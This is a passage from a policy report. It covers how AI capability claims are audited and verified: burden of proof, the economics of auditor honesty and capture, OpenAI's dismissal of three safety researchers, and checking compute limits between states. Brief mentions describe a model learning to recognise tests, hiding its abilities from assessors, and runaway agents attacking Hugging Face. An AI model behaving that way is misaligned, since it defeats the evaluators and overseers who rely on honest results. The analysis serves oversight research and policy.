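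Requiring developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability improves incentives, because a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has to pay for a better test, whereas it would benefit from a poor test if the agency had to prove the danger. But no test can rule out a capability completely, so the law has to state how much doubt it will accept, for example by requiring the upper end of a 95 per cent interval to be below 2. Otherwise every model would count as dangerous indefinitely, and biologists would lose access to useful tools.

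The precautionary rule is easiest to justify for measures that a developer can later reverse. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections related to its higher biological threshold even though it judged Mythos 5 to be below it. The post proposes formal warning levels between the lower and higher thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles for an attacker. Smaller steps would make each disputed judgement matter less, but they would also give the parties more levels to dispute.

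### Second assessors, agreed methods and a standing body

A second assessor can catch errors that the first missed, provided it tests the same version of the model and does not simply repeat the first assessor's choices. The parties should expect some disagreement by chance. If a model truly succeeds in 15 per cent of attempts, an assessor that makes ten attempts has about a 20 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while another may easily see three. The two should pool their attempts before arguing about whose method is better.

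Reviewing a developer's argument is a weaker check than repeating its tests, but it takes fewer resources. In its May review of Anthropic's report on AI-driven research, METR published its original assessment, an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

Agreeing on methods in advance also keeps each side from waiting to see who won before accepting a test. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. These steps protected the trial from accusations of selective reporting, but the trial was still too small. A developer and its critics should therefore also agree on what happens if the result is inconclusive, and what score would change each side's mind.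 Mowshowitz has asked Anthropic for such a score in biology.

Some disputes will remain after all of this, and someone has to decide them. A standing body could do so by a fixed deadline, after reading evidence that the developer will not publish. The European Commission already has this role when a provider contests the presumption of systemic risk, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. Without such an interim rule, whichever party benefits from delay can prolong the dispute.

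Disputes over what a model can do are better kept separate from decisions about how much danger the public should accept. The US Food and Drug Administration can ask outside advisers to vote in public on whether the evidence supports a drug, but the agency makes the decision and is accountable for it. A panel of AI specialists could similarly publish its findings on what a model can do, including any dissent. Legislators, or an agency to which they have given that power, should decide how much danger is acceptable. Specialists have no special authority on that question, and many of them have worked for a developer or for an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules.

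## Why auditors are believed, and how they lose that trust

Most people who rely on a finding about an AI model cannot repeat the tests, so they have to judge the auditor. They need to know how hard it would be for the developer of a dangerous model to get the same certificate, and whether the auditor had more to gain from honesty than from leniency. Economists have studied both questions since the 1970s, and a large experiment in India has tested some of their answers.

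### What makes a certificate informative

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how trade can collapse when buyers cannot see the quality of what they are buying. Suppose the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car should change hands, because buyers value each one more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75. At that price, owners of cars worth more than 0.75 withdraw them too, and buyers will pay only 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades. Dishonesty therefore drives out honest business, in addition to the money that cheated buyers lose.

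A certificate helps only if it is harder to get for a bad product than for a good one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with education. Suppose some workers produce 1 and others 2, employers cannot tell them apart, and each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. If y is below 1, everyone gets the education, so employers learn nothing from it. If y is above 2, no one does. Between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile, so employers can identify these workers even if they learned nothing from their education.

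An audit is therefore informative only if passing it is harder for developers of dangerous models than for developers of safe ones. A high fee does not achieve this, because both pay it. In the hospital example, a developer whose model cannot break into the network only has to submit it, while one whose model can must retrain it, add safeguards, hide the ability or find a lenient auditor. If hiding the ability or finding a lenient auditor is easy, the certificate loses its value.

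One lenient auditor can make every auditor's certificates untrustworthy. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and honest auditors pass 90 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. A certified model then has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Now suppose another auditor passes everything, all the developers of dangerous models go there, and readers cannot tell the auditors apart. Of 100 models, 45 safe ones and 50 dangerous ones get certificates, so a certified model has a 47 per cent chance of being safe, slightly below the 50 per cent chance if nobody had tested anything.

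### Why a certifier may disclose little

Even an honest certifier may prefer to publish very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that in some markets a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard.

Suppose, for example, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and testing costs nothing. If the certifier publishes exact results, sellers of poor products won't pay, because they do better among the uncertified. In the model in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004), the most profitable fee is then 0.25, half of the sellers pay it, and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller. If the certifier instead passes everyone above a very low minimum, a certificate tells buyers almost nothing, but they assume the worst of any product without one. A certified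 product then sells for about 0.5, and nearly every seller will pay almost that much to be certified, so the certifier earns about four times as much.

Real certifiers often work this way. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how much certifiers reveal, notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, gives firms a pass or fail label and typically keeps the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost.

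An agency deciding whether to block a model needs to know how many attempts the assessor made and with what tools. It needs this detail even though *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that less exact disclosure can sometimes keep a certifier credible, by making honest certification more attractive to good producers. If the law lets auditors and their clients decide what a certificate contains, the agency will probably get a pass mark and little else.

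### The price of honesty

An auditor who considers being lenient has to weigh a gain now against business later. Let f be the auditor's yearly profit and d the discount factor, which is how much a year's profit is worth today if it arrives a year later. The profits from next year onwards are then worth

d × f + d² × f + d³ × f + … = d × f / (1 − d)

If readers discover the leniency with probability q, and discovery ends the business, the expected loss is q times this sum. Honesty pays while

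one-off gain < q × d × f / (1 − d)

With f = 1, d = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the auditor's future business is worth 9 years' profit and the limit is 1.8 years' profit. The auditor will therefore refuse a favour worth one year's profit but accept one worth two.

Suppose a developer offers consulting work worth three years' profit in return for a lenient certificate. To make honesty pay, a regulator would have to raise one of the terms to just above these values:

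| Term | Starting value | Value needed | What could raise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q, chance of exposure | 0.20 | 0.33 | Repeat tests, published evidence, informants |
| f, yearly profit from honest work | 1 | 1.67 | Higher fees or more audits |
| d, weight on next year's profit | 0.90 | 0.94 | Longer contracts, secure funding |

The discount factor, d, also includes the chance that the auditor will still be in business, so it may be harder to change than it looks. For an evaluator that depends on short grants and has a 50% chance of closing each year, d is at most 0.5 and the limit falls to 0.2 years' profit.

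Strausz reaches the same condition with q = 1, because buyers in his model always discover a false certificate after using the product. He concludes that honesty requires high fees and is easier to sustain when one certifier has the whole market. If two equal auditors share the work, each has half as much to lose, and the limit falls from 1.8 to 0.9. His case for a single certifier conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can lead certifiers to disclose everything. A regulator that wants both honesty and disclosure will probably have to require disclosure by law and limit competition for clients among auditors.

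Strausz's main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that certified Enron's false accounts and collapsed once the fraud became public. The US Congress responded by restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because it reduces the future income that an auditor risks by certifying false accounts. But consulting work was also a likely reward for leniency, so the restriction reduces both the reward and the income at risk, and its effect depends on which falls more.

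Even without a bribe, an auditor has a reason to be lenient, because skipping work saves money. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease.

The formula also assumes that honesty is safe. If an unfavourable report leads the client to dismiss the auditor with probability h, an honest auditor keeps only a fraction 1 − h of the future profit, and the condition becomes

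one-off gain < (q − h) × d × f / (1 − d)

With q = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the limit halves to 0.9. The limit falls to zero once h reaches 0.2, and an auditor who cares only about money will then slant the report without being offered anything.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether better incentives work. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. An auditor could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the licences of auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly,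 so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
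- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants complied and that 73 per cent of all plants were just under the limit. The repeat measurements found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded it.

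Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. The improvement was incomplete, as the auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

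The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants that remained under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the board also punished most severely, so accurate reports apparently changed behaviour only where a penalty was likely.

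The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts also depend on one another. Auditors who are paid better but never rechecked can take the money and keep reporting as before, and rechecked auditors can still win clients through a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned at random. Two years is also too short to rule out that auditors would eventually collude with the people checking them.

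3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the board approved similar reforms in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

### Credit ratings, Volkswagen and Boeing

Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

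After the crisis, Moody's and Standard & Poor's paid large settlements but remained dominant, partly because regulations and investment rules had long required investors to use ratings. In terms of the formula, they kept their future profit despite being exposed. A law that obliges AI developers to hire auditors could create the same guaranteed income, so it also needs a quick way to remove bad auditors. The comparison fails on how errors are discovered. Thousands of mortgage securities defaulted within a few years, which exposed the poor ratings, but a wrong certificate about biological weapons might never be exposed, or only by a catastrophe.

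Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving ordinary cars with portable measuring equipment, and US regulators made the case public in September 2015. The researchers succeeded because they did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars.

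Outsiders can also test an AI model that is on sale, but not one that a company uses only internally. Testers can measure a car's actual pollution by driving it, at little risk to anyone, but nobody can safely measure real attacks on hospitals. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Late in development, Boeing widened the range of conditions in which flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change until after the first crash, in October 2018. That crash and a second in March 2019 killed 346 people. An authority that delegates testing needs its own way to find out what has changed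 since the assessment.

Embedded AI evaluators are more independent than Boeing's delegates were, because a separate organisation employs them. But they have less enforcement power behind them. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft and eventually grounded the whole fleet, while METR can only publish its findings, within the terms it has agreed to.

### Who controls AI evaluators

The leading American laboratories still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic invited METR to assess its progress, and OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on developers for access, so if it writes a critical report it could still lose future work (h in the formula).

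California's law on verification organisations bans fees that depend on a passing result but allows market-rate fees, and in Gujarat the market rate was too low to cover an honest audit. If developers choose the auditor, competition can push the fee down until thorough work loses money. The European Commission has a stronger position on paper because it can appoint its own experts and demand access.

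Companies can influence evaluators with the prospect of a future job as well as with direct payments. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why a company may prefer to reward a lenient regulator with a well-paid job later rather than a bribe. Unlike a bribe, the job is visible to everyone, so current regulators learn that leniency is rewarded. The model concerns regulators, but AI evaluators are at least as exposed to this incentive, because developers are competing to hire people with the same skills.

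A blanket ban on such moves would make evaluators harder to recruit. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to base the restriction on what the evaluator reported. For example, an evaluator who had recently given a developer a favourable report might have to wait two years before joining it, while one who had criticised it could join immediately. This would remove the reward for leniency, though it might tempt an evaluator who wanted the job to write an unfairly harsh report. Moves from developers to evaluators also need a rule, like the Commission's check on its outside experts' recent links to AI companies.

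### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff are willing to tell them. By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

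On 9 October, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI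 to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because neither side has published the material in question. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which is the issue that matters most for certificates. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell evaluators less, and the evaluators would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

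A written agreement between developer and evaluator could prevent much of this. It would list the subjects that staff may discuss freely, name someone who can quickly approve anything else, and let the evaluator report a refusal. Any dispute would then be about whether someone had broken a known rule.

### Which remedies would help

Pooled funding is affordable. Even at a generous $1 million each, 60 full-time evaluators would cost less per year than Anthropic alone spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. The law would have to require developers to pay into the fund, because a voluntary contributor could threaten to stop paying after a bad report.

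One argument for letting developers pay auditors directly comes from Stahl and Strausz (2017), who find that markets are more transparent when sellers pay for certificates than when buyers do. A certifier that sells to buyers profits from their uncertainty, so it sets its price to preserve that uncertainty. This is a good reason not to rely on customers to commission audits, but it doesn't count against a public fund, which has no need to profit from either side.

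Random assignment would protect honest auditors more than pooled funding would, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor has less power to punish a critical report. In the formula, this moves h towards zero. Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI than for factories, because there are few competent evaluators, some specialise in one kind of risk, and each needs months to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have high start-up costs, so an agency might randomly assign a qualified evaluator to each developer every two or three years.

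Gujarat's rechecks may be the hardest part to copy. An auditor who cheated at ten plants, each with a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, had an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one, but an AI evaluator might sign only two or three certificates a year. A second test of an AI model is also less conclusive than a second pollution reading, because honest assessors can get different results by chance. If an agency rechecks a fifth of certificates and each recheck exposes only half of the lenient ones, q is 0.1 and the limit is 0.9 years' profit. The agency would have to recheck two-fifths of certificates to bring the limit back to 1.8 years' profit. Rechecks also can't reveal a weakness that both assessors share, such as failing to detect that a model is hiding its ability.

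Legal liability adds a penalty, L, to the profit that an exposed auditor loses:

one-off gain < q × (d × f / (1 − d) + L)

With the original figures, it would take a penalty of just over six years' profit to make an auditor turn down a favour worth three. A small non-profit could not pay that without insurance. Auditors who had to pay whenever a certificate proved wrong would also refuse difficult cases or call every model dangerous. Liability works better if it applies to skipped tests and false statements, as in the German BSE case, and not to honest mistakes. Auditors may resist even this. Stolper models certifiers that sell inflated certificates and finds that raising the cost of selling them helps a certifier by making such certificates rarer, but also directly reduces its profit.

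Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of exposure without more tests. California's SB 53 already protects staff who work on critical safety risks at frontier developers if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. It does not give them the same protection for telling a private evaluator. Extending the protection to reports made to designated evaluators would help, provided the evaluators had to keep trade secrets confidential. The protection should also cover the evaluators' own staff, who may be the only people who know that their employer softened a report.

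Publication rights need similar limits, because developers would share few secrets with an auditor who could publish everything. METR's terms at Anthropic, which let it state its conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing, are a reasonable minimum. If the law also gave a public authority the full report, that authority could decide whether each redaction protects a real secret, and the developer would no longer decide which evidence against it the public may see.

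## Checking limits and certificates between states

Within one country, a public authority can demand evidence that a developer keeps from everyone else, and a court can punish a false certificate. Neither remedy works when the American government doubts a claim about a Chinese model, or the reverse, because the two governments share no court that could force either to open a data centre. The code and data an inspector would need to see how a company trained a model would also show a rival how to copy it. The same data centre may also host military work, so each side has reason to suspect that an inspector is a spy.

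States need verification, which means checking a claim without having to trust whoever made it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps: embedded evaluators, agreement among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He puts the third step last partly because compliance is so hard to verify.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains g if it secretly breaks a limit and succeeds, and loses F if others catch it. If p is the chance of detection, the state does better to comply when

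p × F > (1 − p) × g

which is the same as p > g / (g + F). With g = 100 and F = 400, p must exceed 100 / 500, or 20 per cent. An inspection system can therefore miss most violations and still deter them, as long as the penalty is heavy.

The penalty is heavy only if other states have time to impose it. Suppose they can do 400 worth of damage to a cheater whose project needs a year to produce a decisive gain, and proportionally less if the project is faster:

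| Time to a decisive gain | F | Chance of detection needed | Chance needed in each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 400 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 6 months | 200 | 33% | 6.5% |
| 3 months | 100 | 50% | 21% |

When the project takes a quarter of the time, inspectors must be about eleven times as likely to find it in any given month, because they have fewer months to look and the state has less to fear from being caught.

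Nobody can measure g or F, and leaders who expect AI to decide a war may set g far above 100. The condition also leaves out fear. A state that believes its rival is already cheating expects to lose by complying, so suspicion alone can end an agreement both sides would prefer to keep.

### From chips to a test result

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking training limits through the hardware. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Inspectors would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. The design would not affect consumer computers and aims to keep models and data confidential.

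The first of five steps in a full check is to find the chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each controlled good used in nuclear work has between 6 and 59. Chips already in use are harder to trace. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose searching for them using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. They think intelligence services can probably locate a site with around 10,000 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect a search to become difficult below 100.

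Each government declares its data centres and lists the type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in them. Inspectors can compare the list with factory and sales records and investigate any chip that appears in the list but not the records, or vice versa.

In the third step, the operator logs the chips' work and inspectors check a random sample. An H100 running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy about 390 chips for a month. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors who compared snapshots from 770 randomly chosen chips, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, with the operator's log would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one chip from that run.

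An operator could still log a forbidden run as a permitted one, so the fourth step is to recompute a sample. The inspector takes a saved copy of the model from partway through training, repeats a short stretch with the logged code and data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, repeating 60 stretches chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. For a run divided into 10,000 stretches, this takes 0.6 per cent of the original compute. Two honest runs rarely match exactly, so the inspector has to allow some difference, and a cheat could try to hide changes within it. Shavit treated this step as an open research problem. Both sides also have to trust the computer that does the recomputing.

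The last step is to attest a test result without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. A computer that both governments have examined then loads the weights and the test, runs it, and releases only the score and the fingerprint. The test can stay secret too, which matters because a government's questions about biological weapons reveal what its own experts know. The attestation would show that this model got this score, but not that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could. It also would not cover models that the developer never declared.

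*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. They include functions built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that record power use. Combining independent layers raises the chance of catching a violation. If two layers each have a 12 per cent chance, together they have about a 23 per cent chance, which is above the 20 per cent mark that neither reaches alone.

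Most of the technology for these checks does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that states with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon, but it finds that the great majority of methods need years of research first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that could report on their own use and withstand covert tampering by a capable state, and knew of no significant progress towards them. Until the technology is ready, governments would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, seals, electricity meters and spies.

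### A draft treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their 2025 draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It is useful even to readers who reject that aim, because it specifies what a strict international limit would require. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft with a similar purpose.

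| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and slightly below what some near-frontier models of 2025 used. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly and chose a low figure as a precaution.

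To train a model in the middle band, a developer would submit its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, since a new technique would be a sign of forbidden research.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, would update the register every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people could reach the lower limit on unmonitored hardware but would struggle to reach the upper one.

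The draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It assumes that without this ban, the compute needed for a given ability would fall threefold a year. The size limit for unmonitored clusters would then have to fall at the same rate, and governments would eventually have to inspect home computers. The draft also bans work on methods of training across many small sites, because these methods would defeat the monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same draft and studies how to check compliance with the research ban.

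Limits on AI research are probably the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, checks on where researchers work, auditors placed inside some organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so it is feasible to track many of them. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop an alternative approach to AI unnoticed.

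Enforcement starts with a complaint, which the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. The treaty's Executive Council can order up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in any one country, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. It can also call for sanctions or require a state to give up chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

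The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would order inspections by consensus, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The veto would not affect the inspectors already stationed at declared sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would do so at other sites. A treaty that both powers expected to hold would need the chemical weapons rule or something close to it.

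The penalties would also deter some states more than others. A threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small state but is hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. For the two powers that matter most, the most likely penalty is that the other resumes development, which would cancel much of the cheater's gain. It would also restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop, so a government that caught a small violation might prefer to say nothing.

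Inspection could spread secrets, because the treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. The approved list limits the damage, since permitted runs would contain no new methods, but training data could still be valuable or private. The draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. This would reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies, but their sites are also the ones a rival would most want to inspect.

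### What cheaper frontier models change

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations does little to weaken the draft's limit at data centres that follow the rules, because that limit is a hundred times lower. It matters more for what a state could do by breaking the rules. The table uses the same chip speed as before:

| H100s or equivalent | How hard to find | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 10²⁷ |
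| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | Monitoring not required | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

If training a frontier model took 10²⁷ operations, a secret site with 10,000 chips would need three years, and intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing it. If training took 10²⁶ operations, the same site would need four months. Under the assumptions of the deterrence table, deterring a four-month project requires a 43 per cent chance of detection, or about 13 per cent in each month. If efficiency then rose sixfold a year, after two years 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about a month, and nobody could be sure of finding a site that small.

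The forum user backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that covert projects now look easier, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov was less pessimistic because he considered the compute needed for dangerous abilities more important. He suggested that if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10²⁶ operations. His figures are guesses, but they suggest that the disclosure narrows inspectors' margin without removing it.

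A state could also break the treaty openly. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, and the draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself. A real project would take longer, since staff must prepare data and adding chips does not speed up some stages of training, but the other members would still have only weeks, or perhaps months, to react. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, which might lengthen this "breakout time" to a decade or more, but thought the benefit did not clearly justify the cost. They also mention a cheaper option, in which each government could permanently switch off the other's clusters. Because frontier training is now this cheap, the case for such a device is stronger than in 2025.

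The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research, so it lets people keep using them. This seemed true in August 2025 but is now doubtful. Amodei considers AI's growing ability to build its successors the main reason for the faster progress since about the summer of 2026. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could do such research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that use is much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to tell whether a model running in a permitted data centre was serving customers or inventing a better training method.

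Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their proposal would work if governments adopted it immediately. A year of delay has since weakened it, as they expected. With a sixfold yearly gain, restoring the original margin would mean lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to fewer than three, less than an ordinary AI server contains.

### Joint tests, a hotline and a compact

Governments have so far tried much smaller steps. Belfield imagined an international AI agency growing out of the network of national AI institutes, whose members would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, and only later try inspecting data centres. The first stage has begun, and in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. When institutes in the network ran the same tests on one of Meta's models, small differences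 in method affected how well they could reproduce each other's results. Allies have to resolve such differences before they can rely on each other's tests, and a rival could mistake the differences for cheating. China was not a founding member of the network.

The United States and China have started with an alert system, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were kept out of the talks. Days later, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the US statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese statement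 uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders' meeting had ended without a formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

In November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

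A hotline does not verify anything, because each side decides what to report. An alert about one's own model is still fairly credible, since a government gains little by inventing an embarrassing accident. The other side can infer almost nothing from silence. The hotline would be most useful if, in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, runaway agents from one country reached systems in the other and the victim had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate.

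Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejects global AI rules, while Xi urges the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be even harder to check than a compute limit, because an inspector can count chips but cannot see whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation before approving it.

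Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and President Trump had rejected global rules eleven days before Burnham's call. Independent checks could add most to the hotline, provided the compact specifies who does the checking and what they may see.

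### Export controls as leverage and as a grievance

To encourage countries to join an international agreement, Belfield proposed that only those whose rules an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, much as countries that accept nuclear inspections can buy reactor technology. Scher and colleagues use the same incentive, with chip sales normally approved for members and refused to everyone else.

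The United States does not use this leverage to secure inspections. It lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence, but China cannot gain access to better chips by accepting inspections. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the chip restrictions among the frictions between the two countries.

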